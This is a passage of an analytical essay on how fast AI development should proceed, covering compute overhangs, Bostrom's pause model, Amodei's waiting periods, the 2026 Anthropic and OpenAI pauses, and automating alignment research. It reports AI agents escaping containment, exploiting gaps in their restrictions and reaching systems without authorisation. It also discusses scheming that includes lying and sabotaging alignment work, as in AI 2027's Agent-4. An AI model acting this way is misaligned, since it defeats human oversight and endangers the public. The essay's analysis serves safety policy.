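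Suppose that algorithms and physical compute each multiply effective compute by 3.5 every year. If developers stop all training and research for a year while factories keep making chips, physical compute still grows 3.5-fold, which is worth about half a year of normal progress. That progress could arrive almost at once when training resumes, so the world may lose six months of the year it gained.

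A commenter on the 2023 essay used the same ratio, six months gained now for three months lost later. On that estimate, the pause loses more than it gains if a month during takeoff is worth more than two months before it. The essay argues that later months are worth more because researchers can study very powerful systems and regulators can see what they are dealing with. Another commenter guessed that time during takeoff is ten times as valuable for alignment research. If both estimates are right, a year's pause would gain 12 early months and lose six later ones, which are worth 60 early months.

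The argument is much weaker if somebody controls the pace throughout takeoff. They could stop the chip stock from growing during the pause, or let developers use the extra chips only gradually afterwards. One commenter thought chip production might be easier to coordinate than software because it depends on a fragile supply chain across several countries. An overhang is therefore most worrying if control might end suddenly, either because a treaty collapses or one country secretly stops complying.

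Altman also argued that coordination would be easier if AI came soon. According to the essay, this was because in 2023 there were only a handful of frontier companies, all of them Western, and most took AI risk seriously. A few years later there might be more companies, including less cautious ones and Chinese competitors.

Critics replied that companies can't simply choose a slow takeoff. One commenter thought its speed depended mostly on the technology, and that companies had more power to bring AI forward than to slow it down later. The commenter imagined two equally likely worlds. In one, takeoff is fast whatever companies do, and building sooner lowers the chance of survival from 1% to 0%. In the other, overhangs matter a lot, and building sooner raises the chance of survival from 5% to 50%. On average, the chance of survival is 25% if companies build sooner and 3% if they don't. These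 numbers are made up, and the advantage of building sooner comes from the assumed rise from 5% to 50% in the second world.

In early 2024, the forum post *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* raised another objection to Altman's chip-making ambitions. It argued that making many more chips could create the overhang he wanted to prevent, unless developers used them immediately.

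Events since then have mostly weakened the case for the strategy. Building quickly didn't keep the number of capable developers small, and Chinese open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by only months in cyber tests. The acceleration METR found at Anthropic didn't depend on faster growth in training compute. Using every available chip early therefore doesn't prevent it, and may bring it forward by producing useful research models sooner. In September 2026, Altman himself agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development.

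The 2023 argument's claim that time spent close to takeoff is more valuable than time spent earlier has held up better. It is true if Amodei is right that researchers can learn far more from current models than from those of 2023. That is a reason to slow down once such models exist, but it is a reason to reach them sooner only if rushing makes the later slowdown longer.

### Adopting a technology while its harms are unknown

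Releasing AI gradually may also be best if some harms are hard to undo. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which every sector can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. The new technology has a 20% chance of turning out to have disastrous uses, in which case the disaster comes after 20 years on average. A sector already using the technology then has a 50% chance of being unable to switch back. A sector that can't switch back would suffer yearly damage worth one to five times what it produces with the technology.

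Let $\mu$ be the chance that a disaster is still to come, $\lambda$ the yearly rate at which it arrives if there is one, and $\eta$ the chance that a sector can't switch back. As years pass without a disaster, people become more confident that there won't be one:

$$\mu(t)=\frac{\mu_0e^{-\lambda t}}{1-\mu_0+\mu_0e^{-\lambda t}}$$

In the simplest version, a sector should adopt the technology once

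$$Q_N-Q_O>\mu\lambda\eta\left[\frac{Q_O}{\rho-g_O}+\frac{(\delta-1)Q_N}{\rho-g_N}\right]$$

Here $Q_N$ and $Q_O$ are the output from the new and old technologies, $g_N$ and $g_O$ their growth rates, $\rho$ the discount rate and $\delta$ the damage relative to output. The left side is the extra output from switching this year. The right side is the chance that a disaster traps the sector this year, times what the sector would lose from then on. With a 4% discount rate and 2% growth in the old technology, the formula gives the following path as long as no disaster happens.

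| Years | Chance of a disaster still to come | Sectors using the technology if it grows at 2.6% a year | Sectors using it if it grows at 3.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | None | Under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 60 | 1% | All | All |

A technology that improves faster should eventually spread more slowly. Its greater abilities do more damage if people misuse them, and waiting sacrifices relatively little because more of its value lies in the distant future. If the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster improvement instead favours faster adoption.

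In this model, private companies adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. A tax on all sectors would make them wait, but it couldn't change which sectors adopt first. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore also consider banning the technology in the sectors where it could do the most harm until it looks fairly safe, while letting the other sectors choose freely.

The result depends on people learning about the danger at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. The argument for small releases rests on nearly the opposite assumption. If people learn only from use, they could wait 40 years and learn nothing, so some early use in sectors where mistakes are reversible would be worthwhile. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that this could justify experiments. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans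 (2024) also considers when adoption should be faster or slower, and how this depends on other policies that limit harm.

The model also assumes that the technology improves at the same rate however few sectors use it. It therefore supports slower release or adoption, but doesn't address slower training or a catastrophe that begins inside an AI company. Its figure of 40 to 60 years doesn't apply directly to takeoff either, because the model works only if the new technology grows more slowly than the discount rate, which it sets at 4% a year.

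### Limiting what a model may do

If the danger comes from what AI systems can do in the world, developers could build very intelligent ones but restrict their access. Luuk (2026) argues for this approach in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*. He uses "control" to mean the actions that a system can carry out with its permissions, tools and physical access. A mediocre system that runs a power grid can do far more harm than a brilliant one with no access. He recommends giving each system as few permissions as possible, keeping dangerous knowledge from it, and requiring independent approval for critical actions.

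Luuk simulates agents that search for improvements by testing one idea after another. More intelligent agents choose better ideas, but they don't run each test any faster. In a digital setting, a highly intelligent agent finishes 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one, but only 2.8 times as fast when approvals are mandatory. To see why, suppose a task takes the ordinary agent 90 days and the intelligent one 10. If approvals add 30 days for both, they need 120 and 40 days, so the intelligent agent is three times as fast instead of nine.

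The exact multiples mean little, because Luuk chose the numbers that represent intelligence. His more useful finding is that physical experiments and approvals limit the speed of even a perfect researcher. He accepts that this constraint is weakest in purely digital work, where tests are quick. Much AI research is digital, so limits on autonomy would slow takeoff only if they covered the research itself, for example by requiring a person's approval before each large training run.

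Luuk doubts that limiting intelligence would work better than limiting control. He argues that if takeoff is fast, nobody can reduce a running system's intelligence in time, and if it is slow, limits on control also have time to work. But he overlooks the option of not training the more intelligent system. In his own simulations, less intelligent agents make slower progress in every setting.

The most serious objection is that capable systems may not stay within their limits. Free Press Journal recounts that in 2026, two OpenAI models escaped containment and breached Hugging Face, and another accessed Australia's health system database. Luuk replies that a system can't break every barrier just because it is superintelligent. It has to find a flaw, have the access needed to exploit it, and act before anyone responds.

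Tests of GPT-6.2 Astra give some support to both sides. Infobae reports that, when given recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine, the model ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. But in tests by the security firm Irregular, no model could break into a fully protected target, and the 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved. Strong barriers can still hold, but a barrier that stops one model may not stop the next. Limits on autonomy can replace slower training only while developers strengthen them as quickly as the models improve.

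Companies will also have a stronger incentive to remove these limits as AI becomes more capable, because waiting for approval will take up a larger share of its time. In the example with 30 days of approvals, the ordinary agent spends a quarter of its time waiting, while the intelligent one spends three-quarters.

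## Pauses of weeks or months near the threshold

Suppose developers or governments can stop AI development for only six months in total. Many people think they should save those months until just before AI becomes dangerous. Researchers could then study the systems that might be dangerous, or similar ones. If the pause came years earlier, they would have to guess what those systems would be like.

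In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked developers to immediately stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, for at least six months. In the debate that followed, some people preferred what became known that year as a "surgical pause", a short stop at the moment when it would do the most good. This also suits a developer that is ahead of its rivals, because any lead it uses up on an early pause is no longer available for a later one.

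It is hard to recognise when to pause. In Gan's scenario, half of the rise in capability comes in the last three of 18 months, so a company that planned to stop halfway through that rise but noticed three months late would already have reached the end. A surgical pause should probably begin somewhat earlier than looks ideal, because stopping too late may be irreversible, while stopping too early wastes only part of the pause.

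### Hurrying to the capability, then stopping

Bostrom builds such a pause into his model of life expectancy. Phase 1 lasts until developers have a system they could deploy as a full AGI, and Phase 2 is a deliberate pause before they deploy it widely. Safety researchers can study only weaker systems in Phase 1, but during the pause they can run the actual system under controlled conditions, look for ways it fails and use it to help with the safety work. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" early in the pause, with rapid progress that slows as researchers solve the easier problems.

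The table shows the rates he assumes in one version and how they would change a risk that starts at 20% when the system first exists.

| Stage of the pause | Length | Share of remaining risk removed per year | Risk at the end | Percentage points removed per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very rapid progress | 3.6 months | 70% | 13.9% | 1.7 |
| Fast progress | 1 year | 25% | 10.5% | 0.3 |
| Slower progress | 5 years | 5% | 8.1% | 0.04 |
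| Very slow progress | No end | 2% | Keeps falling | About 0.01 |

Before the system exists, work that removes 5% of the same risk each year would lower it by less than 0.1 percentage points a month. A month of work just after the system appears would therefore remove about 20 times as much risk as a month just before. Bostrom chose these rates to illustrate the idea, and nobody has measured them.

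He then calculates the best length for the pause, assuming the same discounting, better life after launch and mild caution as in the last row of the earlier table on what people value. The starting risk here is the risk of launching today, so it declines during Phase 1.

| When the system exists | Safety progress outside the two fast stages | 5% starting risk | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
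| Now | 5% a year | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| Now | 10% | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 4.1 years | 6.3 years |
| In 5 years | 5% | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years |
| In 5 years | 10% | 1.5 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 3 years |
| In 10 years | 5% | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| In 20 years | 10% | No pause | No pause | 3.6 months | 3.6 months |

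Pauses of 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years keep appearing because Bostrom's stages end at those points. His model is good evidence that a pause should last about as long as the windfall does, but it can't establish how long the windfall lasts.

Further waiting becomes less worthwhile because risk falls more slowly while the harms of delay continue. In the first table, waiting another year after the first 1.3 years would reduce risk by only about half a percentage point. During that year, 2.5% of people would die in Bostrom's model, and everyone else would wait longer for a better life.

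That death rate is too high for a short wait, as discussed earlier, but Bostrom also tries a very low one. If hardly anyone died during the pause and the system existed now, with 5% progress outside the fast stages, the best pause would stay at 1.3 years for a 20% risk, but rise from 1.3 years to 6.3 for a 50% risk and from 6.3 to 18 for an 80% risk. Halving the discount rate as well would lengthen these pauses to 5.1, 14.9 and 33.8 years. So the advice to pause only briefly depends a great deal on how impatient people are, especially if the risk is high.

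### Whether hurrying makes sense

If the windfall comes only once the system exists, that is a reason to build it sooner. Suppose the starting risk is 20%, the system would normally take five years, and safety work removes 5% of the risk a year until the system is built. In Bostrom's model, the best choice is to build the system immediately, if that were possible, and then pause for 1.3 years, which would leave a 10.5% risk at launch. Taking the normal five years and then pausing for 9.4 months would lower the risk to 9.4%. Hurrying would therefore add about one percentage point of risk and bring the launch forward by almost four and a half years.

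Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A commenter on the paper had been calling the same approach the "Tokyo Drift strategy", in which a driver accelerates towards a cliff and pulls the handbrake at the last second.

The calculation assumes that developers get the full windfall however hastily they build the system. If hurrying made them miss the very rapid stage, the risk would still be 15% after a year of fast progress. If the starting risk is 80%, hurrying is not optimal in the model for this five-year case. Bostrom thinks technical difficulty and competition largely determine when the system arrives, so the length of the pause may be easier to choose than the arrival date.

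A more serious problem is that catastrophe in the model can happen only at launch. In the model, a system waiting in the laboratory can't escape, sabotage safety research or be stolen. Yet the attack on Hugging Face began during internal testing. In one version, Bostrom represents a more dangerous world by doubling the yearly death rate once the system exists, which shortens the best pause at a 20% risk from 1.3 years to 6.6 months. But a pause would do more good if developers could make the wait safer, for instance by isolating the system.

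They also need to use what they learn. In another version of the model, nobody knows the starting risk, which could be anything from 1% to 99%, and developers test the system each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth. The tests are crude, since a system with a 20% risk passes four times out of five. Even so, if the system exists now, developers following the best policy launch after an average of 1.4 years when the starting risk was 1%, and after 7.3 years when it was 80%. Compared with the best fixed pause, testing delays the average launch by about a year in this case and reduces the average risk from 22.9% to 20.6%. If progress in the third stage is 10% a year instead of 5%, testing brings the average launch forward by about two years but raises the average risk by 1.5 percentage points.

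### Pauses that do harm

Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could be worse than none. If it came too early, people might decide that it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. Rules might produce paperwork that crowds out real safety work. Development might move to secret programmes or less careful countries. If the pause exempted national security, development might also move into the military, where outsiders would see less of it.

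A pause meant to be short might also never end. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who has decided to go in but balks at the cold water. Each time the launch date arrives, people may think "not today" and choose a new one.

A pause by the leading developer avoids many of these problems because it needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. But Bostrom thinks any lead is only a few months, so the pause would have to be short. A government moratorium could last longer, but it would be more likely to bring bureaucracy or military control, or to become permanent. He suggests that if the United States and China were level, they could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that the biggest data centres were idle.

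One commenter on the paper thought the dangers it listed were mostly straw men. The commenter wrote that pausing too early might have been a mistake in 2023 but was unlikely to be one in 2026. That seems right if current models are already advanced enough to teach researchers a lot, as Amodei believes. But the warnings about secret and military programmes don't depend on the date, and such programmes could still undermine a pause that covers only some developers.

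### Waiting periods between models

Amodei calls the present "this most treacherous stretch of the journey" and wants to slow down without stopping. Among other measures, he proposes a waiting period before a new model may help build its successors. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, he thinks models can't yet build their successors without human help but may be able to soon, and that waiting periods would stop the process "from accelerating out of control".

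Anthropic's own wait is 14 days, much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require, though the company may lengthen it. The wait applies only to work on the capabilities of future models, so safety researchers can use the new model immediately. The delay comes after the system exists, which is the right place for it by Bostrom's account.

A wait between models limits how often better AI can speed up AI research. This can happen about four times a year with 90-day waits, six times with 60-day waits and 26 times with 14-day waits. In the earlier example, a company's models A, B and C each double the speed of its research. While a new model waits, the company can continue its research with the previous one at half the speed, so each wait delays the company by half the length of the wait.

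| Wait after each model | Most feedback rounds a year | Months from model A to model D | A 20% risk after one wait, at Bostrom's fastest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | 10.5 | 20% |
| 14 days | 26 | 11.2 | 19.1% |
| 60 days | 6 | 13.5 | 16.4% |
| 90 days | 4 | 15 | 14.9% |

A 14-day wait therefore makes little difference to speed or risk. A 90-day wait could matter if the safety windfall is real, but it doesn't limit the number of new models. In the example, model C can build D's successor in six weeks, so the company would finish it before the 90-day rule allowed anyone to use D for research.

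These waits also do not limit how much each generation improves on the last. If every generation doubled the length of task that AI can complete, a 90-day wait would allow a 16-fold increase in a year, a 60-day wait a 64-fold increase, and a 14-day wait a 67-million-fold increase. Other limits would stop progress long before that last figure. But if each generation brought a tenfold gain, even the 90-day wait would allow a 10,000-fold increase in a year.

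Developers might respond to a waiting period by saving up improvements and releasing them in larger steps, because a larger step doesn't mean a longer wait. Larger steps give people less chance to notice trouble early. Amodei's proposed law applies only to much more capable models, so developers might instead make many small upgrades that each stay below the limit. A waiting period therefore works best with a limit on the total gain, such as his rule that blocks models whose safety lags behind their capability.

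### What Anthropic did with six weeks

Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks comes before pretraining, the first large stage of training, so it can't produce a windfall from studying the new system. In Bostrom's model, six weeks of work that reduces risk at 5% a year would lower a 20% risk to 19.9%, while six weeks of work just after the system existed would lower it to 17.4%.

But Anthropic also put more people on safety work, which could speed that work up. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is moving more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models to projects such as alignment. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens had already moved. The company now trains sensitive models on isolated computing clusters, which makes them harder to steal,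 and is gradually replacing outside software with its own. It also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

That is a lot of repairs in a short time, and it fits Bostrom's expectation that the easiest problems come first. The number of repairs doesn't show how much the danger fell, though, since one remaining flaw may be enough for a thief. Most of the results Anthropic has described also concern security, and it is much less clear whether alignment improves as quickly when people work on it for six weeks.

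Anthropic continued smaller research during the delay, according to UA.News, and Amodei expects this to make up some of the lost time but by no means all of it. Safety teams therefore gained the full six weeks, while capabilities were set back by less than that. Some of the improvements from those weeks may arrive together in the next model, which would be a small version of the overhang that longer pauses risk.

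### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it was slowing down because of the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra might have critical cyber abilities. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI later wrote in *Path to Astra* that it had halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to deploy, and had held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. It used the time to secure its research environments, monitor more of its models' written reasoning and work on alignment.

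Within a month of restarting that run, OpenAI paused again, this time stopping the training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety and security work. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* reports that the pause followed several security breaches. In one, an agent in a training task exploited a gap in its internet restrictions to reach a public chatbot service, and users' images leaked. Agents had also gained unauthorised access to government websites.

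OpenAI had resumed training by the time it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, but it apparently never published a test it had to pass before restarting.

The August pause evidently didn't stop agents from getting past their restrictions. Perhaps two weeks was too short, or perhaps the engineers couldn't have found the gap until an agent used it. If the second is true, a longer pause in August might not have helped much, and developers would learn more by continuing slowly under tighter limits. Cutting off internet access, which OpenAI did after the September pause, protects against such gaps even if no one predicts them.

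### Too short or too expensive

Some critics think six weeks or 90 days is far too little. The Plan A summary by Rodriguez and Cox calls alignment probably solvable, "but not in three months". Kokotajlo doesn't expect people to solve it in time. Mowshowitz finds even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" and says Amodei's essay doesn't explain why the company could build superintelligence safely. He wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant developer took part, because the answer would separate Amodei's fear of losing to China from his view of the danger.

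Much of this disagreement is about the size of the windfall. If safety work removes 70% of the remaining risk per year once the right system exists, 90 days reduces a 20% risk to 14.9%. At 10% a year, the risk is still 19.5% after the 90 days. Someone who expects the slower rate will see a surgical pause as a small delay before a very dangerous step. Security work provides some evidence for the faster rate, but nobody has shown a comparable burst of progress in alignment.

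Other critics doubt that pauses are practical. Scientific American quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who said after an earlier appeal from Anthropic that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown because Elon Musk would never agree to one. He also doubted that Amodei was sincere. Anthropic and OpenAI have since accepted some delay, which counts against the strongest version of this view. But each stopped alone and briefly, so neither case shows that all the leading companies would stop together.

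A company that pauses alone loses ground to its competitors. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that OpenAI says its September pause did real harm to its competitive position, and that it often makes such decisions without knowing whether other companies follow similar standards. A company with a three-month lead could wait 90 days once, or 14 days six times, before a competitor caught up. Investors didn't seem alarmed by Anthropic's delay. Its shares were up about 8% on the morning Amodei announced it, though they had been volatile since the company went public that month.

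Delay also leads to more deaths if it postpones cures. About 15 million people die in 90 days, and about 12 million of them would have survived, on average, with an immediate launch that had a 20% risk of killing everyone. This assumes that superintelligence would end most deaths at once, which strongly favors launching sooner. Even then, a 90-day wait prevents more deaths on average than it causes if safety work removes at least 3% of the remaining risk per year. At 10% a year, it would prevent about 40 million deaths on average, and at Bostrom's fastest rate, more than 400 million. These figures count only people already alive.

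## Staying at roughly human-level AI to work on alignment

People who think 90 days is far too short to solve alignment may want to pause for years once AI is about as good as human researchers, so that many copies of it could work on alignment before anyone built something smarter. One example is Plan A's pause at the level of top human experts, which would last from 2035 to 2040 (Gan 2026, *Agreements Have a Clock*). In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

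The proposal depends on four premises:

1. AI at about the level of human researchers can do useful alignment work.
2. It is weak enough for people to supervise.
3. Developers can hold progress at that level.
4. The work done there makes the next step safer.

### Why use AI researchers

In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says he used to judge the difficulty of alignment by how hard it would be for people to align a superintelligence on their own. He now thinks it is better to ask whether people can build an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as top human experts.

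If people could align a superintelligence unaided, they could also build an alignment MVP, because an aligned superintelligence would count as one. But they might be able to build a weaker MVP even if they couldn't align a superintelligence themselves. It could then help with the remaining alignment work, and its copies would work much faster than human experts, who are scarce. Carlsmith thinks this speed matters most once AI has accelerated capabilities research, because safety work that still depended on people would fall behind.

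He thinks developers would still need to slow down if AIs could do alignment research. They might give an alignment MVP too little time or compute, and he considers a frantic burst of alignment research during a fast takeoff extremely dangerous. But he doubts that governments can sustain a very long pause, so he wants to use AI to get as much alignment research as possible done during a shorter one.

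### How much time different plans allow

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025), describes five levels of effort. In Plan A, a strong international agreement allows ten years for safety work and a slow takeoff. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. In Plan C, the leading company uses its lead of two to nine months for safety work. In Plan D, a small team does the work inside a company that otherwise does little about safety, and in Plan E hardly anyone tries.

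Greenblatt estimates a 7% risk of AI takeover under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. The forum post *The current bottleneck is political will* describes Plan D as roughly today's world and reports his tentative estimate of about 45% for it. If time alone explained the fall from 45% to 7%, each of Plan A's ten years would remove about 17% of the remaining risk. But Plan A also includes enforcement and far more investment in safety, so the effect of time is probably smaller.

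*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a rough draft of what a responsible company with a lead of 1–12 months should do under Plan C. By default, the company should pause when its AI is capable enough to take over AI research and safety work, and spend most of its lead at that level. The AI would be less help if the company paused earlier, and if it went further, people would probably have to hold the AI back anyway until they understood its research well enough to trust it. The company would then hand management of AI development to the AI systems, if they seemed trustworthy enough.

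The roadmap offers little assurance of safety, since a few months may not be enough time for the alignment work. It calls a takeover by misaligned AI "arguably the most likely outcome".

### The slowdown in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional slowdown that succeeds within months. A company called OpenBrain has a model, Agent-4, that makes its AI research 70 times as fast but seems to be working against the company. A Chinese rival is two months behind. In October 2027, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to slow down.

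OpenBrain cuts off the memory that Agent-4's copies share, so they can't easily coordinate. Researchers question isolated copies about their work, and the copies tell contradictory lies. The researchers discover that Agent-4 has mostly worked out how to interpret models' internals, and has hidden this so that it can make its successor loyal to itself. OpenBrain shuts it down and trains Safer-1, which has to reason in plain English. Safer-1 speeds up research only 20-fold and is still misaligned, but people can read its reasoning and catch any serious plotting.

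Researchers then use Safer-1 to test one training method after another. By January 2028 they have Safer-2, which is aligned and can oversee the next model. Safer-3 follows in February. It is better than top human experts at nearly every cognitive task and speeds up AI research 200-fold.

If alignment research sped up as much as AI research in general, three months at 20 times the ordinary speed would equal five years of ordinary work. The story isn't evidence that this would be enough, because its authors set out to write a more hopeful ending. They say the ending isn't a recommendation, though they think slowing down was the better choice. Kokotajlo and Larsen later helped write Plan A, which recommends a much longer stop.

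Even this short slowdown makes OpenBrain lose its lead. It regains it only because the US government has effectively shut down the AI projects of five American competitors and sold OpenBrain most of their compute.

### What a longer stay buys

Suppose a company has a fixed amount of compute and uses 5% of it for safety during an 18-month takeoff. If it stretches takeoff to five years, it can do 3.3 times as much safety computing. If it instead raises the safety share to 50%, it can do 10 times as much. Doing both gives 33 times as much.

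Safety results needn't grow in proportion. Researchers try the most promising ideas first, some experiments have to wait for the results of others, and people can check only so much work. Gan assumes that half of ordinary safety learning needs no dedicated compute, and that the other half grows with the square root of the safety share, $s$. Compared with a 5% share, learning is then faster by a factor of

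$$y=\frac12+\frac12\sqrt{\frac{s}{0.05}}$$

Quadrupling the share makes learning only 1.5 times as fast, and increasing it tenfold makes learning 2.1 times as fast. The next table applies this formula to the example. Its last two columns show how much safety research reduces the later danger if a year of research at the 5% share removes either 10% of that danger or 64% (Gan's starting value).

| Policy | Safety compute | Safety knowledge | Danger removed at 10% a year | Danger removed at 64% a year |
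|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months, 5% share | 1 | 1 | 15% | 79% |
| 18 months, 50% share | 10 times | 2.1 times | 28% | 96% |
| Five years, 5% share | 3.3 times | 3.3 times | 41% | 99.4% |
| Five years, 50% share | 33 times | 6.9 times | 67% | Over 99.9% |

Under this formula, taking 3.3 times as long achieves more than using ten times as much compute for safety each month. If safety research is very productive, devoting a high share of compute to it removes most of the danger even in 18 months. If safety research is slow, the extra years help a lot, but a third of the danger remains even after five years at the higher share.

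With good AI researchers, compute might be worth more than Gan assumes, because it would also pay for more researchers.

If compute kept growing, stretching takeoff would increase safety compute much more. With compute doubling every six months, a five-year takeoff would provide 146 times as much safety compute as an 18-month one, even if safety's share stayed at 5%. But half of it would arrive in the last six months, too late for researchers to build on most of the results.

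### Whether AI can do the research

In Anthropic's April 2026 experiment, Claude agents did far better than two human researchers on an alignment problem with a clear score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested more open-ended work. Agents using Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering on research questions from two unpublished conference papers, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, gave similar results.

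The two cases show that an agent can complete all the technical work without producing research that an expert accepts. They are too few to establish a success rate, and companies have released stronger models since July.

In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues compared automated alignment researchers with 28 human researchers on ten target failures. Fixed targets make a comparison easier, but they can't show whether AI would notice a failure not on the list, or whether its solutions would work in a much stronger model.

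Carlsmith suggests that some alignment work is harder to automate because it is harder to judge. Work is easiest to judge when the goal is to raise a number, such as a model's score on an honesty test. Next comes ordinary empirical science, where people can run another experiment if they doubt a result. Conceptual work, such as deciding which dangers matter or whether an overall safety argument holds, is the hardest to judge because people often can do little more than think and argue about it.

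He is cautiously optimistic that an alignment MVP mainly requires empirical work. AI could do much of this work and use it to find better ways of checking conceptual work. For example, it could test whether debate between two AI systems helps people reach the right answer. But he expects making superintelligence safe will also require conceptual advances, and even experts disagree about which existing alignment research is good.

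### Research that only looks right

Researchers usually have good reason to believe that a colleague was trying to get a paper right. They have less evidence of this for an AI, so they need to check its work more carefully. AI can help them check, but Carlsmith doubts that this help will always be enough. He imagines a large team of untrained workers evaluating a new paper in string theory. Even if they broke the task into small pieces and listened to AI systems debate it, they might not be able to judge the paper. Top experts can understand the work of an AI at their own level, so it should be much easier to evaluate than the work of a superhuman AI.

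Companies also need reliable ways to judge AI's work in biology and in their own capabilities research, so they have a commercial reason to solve part of this problem. But the solutions may come too late, and a mistake about alignment could be far worse than a failed product.

The worst case is scheming, in which AI pretends to be aligned while secretly seeking power. In the scenario *AI 2027*, an AI called Agent-4 sabotages only the small part of alignment research that it expects to solve alignment or expose its scheming, so a random sample of its work would look good. Researchers become suspicious partly because disturbing the model's internal processing makes it better at some alignment tasks, as if it had been putting effort into doing them badly.

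Carlsmith sees three ways to deal with scheming. Developers could use AI that doesn't scheme, perhaps because it has no long-term goals. They could learn to detect and prevent scheming. Or they could use AI that might be scheming, but only for work they can check very thoroughly, and prevent it from causing a catastrophe in other ways. He finds the last option frightening and would look for another plan first. If developers do use such AI, he wants that to be temporary.

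The danger of keeping the AI in use also depends on how capable it is when progress stops. Suppose a company in Gan's scenario goes at full speed to top-expert-dominating AI, then stays there for five years with half its compute on safety. The formulas imply a 96% chance of catastrophe during those five years. If the company stops about three months earlier, halfway through the rise in capability, the chance is 26%. If the danger at any given time is a tenth as high, the chances are 28% and 3%.

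Most of this risk comes early in the stay, before safety research has time to reduce it. Plan A would reach top-expert level much more slowly, after years of safety work, so staying there should be less dangerous. But a company that hurries to human-level AI and plans to make it safe afterwards may stop too late.

### No single human level

AI doesn't reach human level at everything at once. In *AI 2027*, Agent-2 is almost as good as top human experts at designing and running experiments, but only as good as a below-average OpenBrain scientist at choosing which experiments to run. Even Safer-1, the weakest of the safer models, is superhuman in some ways if it makes research 20 times as fast.

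Suppose AI matches experts at coding two years before it matches them at conceptual research. If the length of the coding tasks it can complete doubles every four months, that length will grow 64-fold over those two years. People who wait for an AI that can do all of alignment research may therefore have to supervise a vastly superhuman programmer.

The *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* acknowledges this problem. Its stopping point depends on what safety work requires, so if AI is especially bad at conceptual research, AI research as a whole may already be extremely fast when the pause begins. A company could stop earlier, let AI do the empirical work and leave more of the conceptual work to people. It could also try to improve only the skills that safety work needs.

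Narrow improvements can make AI more capable in general. Many methods for getting honest, careful alignment research out of a model would also get better capabilities research out of it. Keeping AI at roughly human level therefore means testing models throughout that period and restricting some safety research, as well as cancelling the next big training run.

### How long the stop can last

A longer stay gives thieves more time to steal the model, and they wouldn't be bound by the pause. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a successful theft is 2% a month. The chance of at least one theft is then about 6% over three months and 70% over five years. At 0.2% a month, it is still 11% over five years. A company planning to stay for years therefore needs much better security than one planning to stay for weeks.

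Stopping at human-level AI leaves a much more valuable target for thieves than stopping at a weaker model. In *AI 2027*, stealing Agent-1 would let China do AI research nearly 50% faster. Stealing a model like Safer-1 could speed up that research far more, with enough compute.

Poor security can also be a reason to slow down earlier. If a rival advances mostly by copying the leader, it slows down when the leader does, so the leader loses little of its lead. The roadmap suggests that in that case American companies might go only as fast as China would by default, and save their remaining lead for when they reach human-level AI.

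Even without theft, a rival could secretly keep developing its own AI. Gan models a country that is six months behind the leader and initially gets about 81% of its progress from the leader's ideas. If the leader halts, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because it has fewer and fewer of the leader's ideas left to copy. After a two-year joint pause, growth in compute would shorten this to about 5.7 months for a secret effort, leaving the other country less time to notice and respond.

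In Gan's example, this makes voluntary cooperation worthwhile for about 19 months. Verified safety research on both sides extends this to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring instead extends it to about 32. All three fall well short of Plan A's five years, though his inputs are illustrative and better verification could change the result. If the countries also stopped adding compute, a secret effort wouldn't get faster in this way, but safety researchers would have a fixed supply of compute, as in the example with 33 times the safety compute.

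### Whether the next step becomes safer

In *AI 2027*, each trusted model helps people understand its successor. Safer-3 is no longer transparent to people, but Safer-2 can still understand it. This is a reasonable way to extend human-level work to stronger AI, but a mistake at one step could carry over to every later step. If Safer-2 only seemed aligned, it could make Safer-3 loyal to itself, as Agent-4 had planned to do with its successor.

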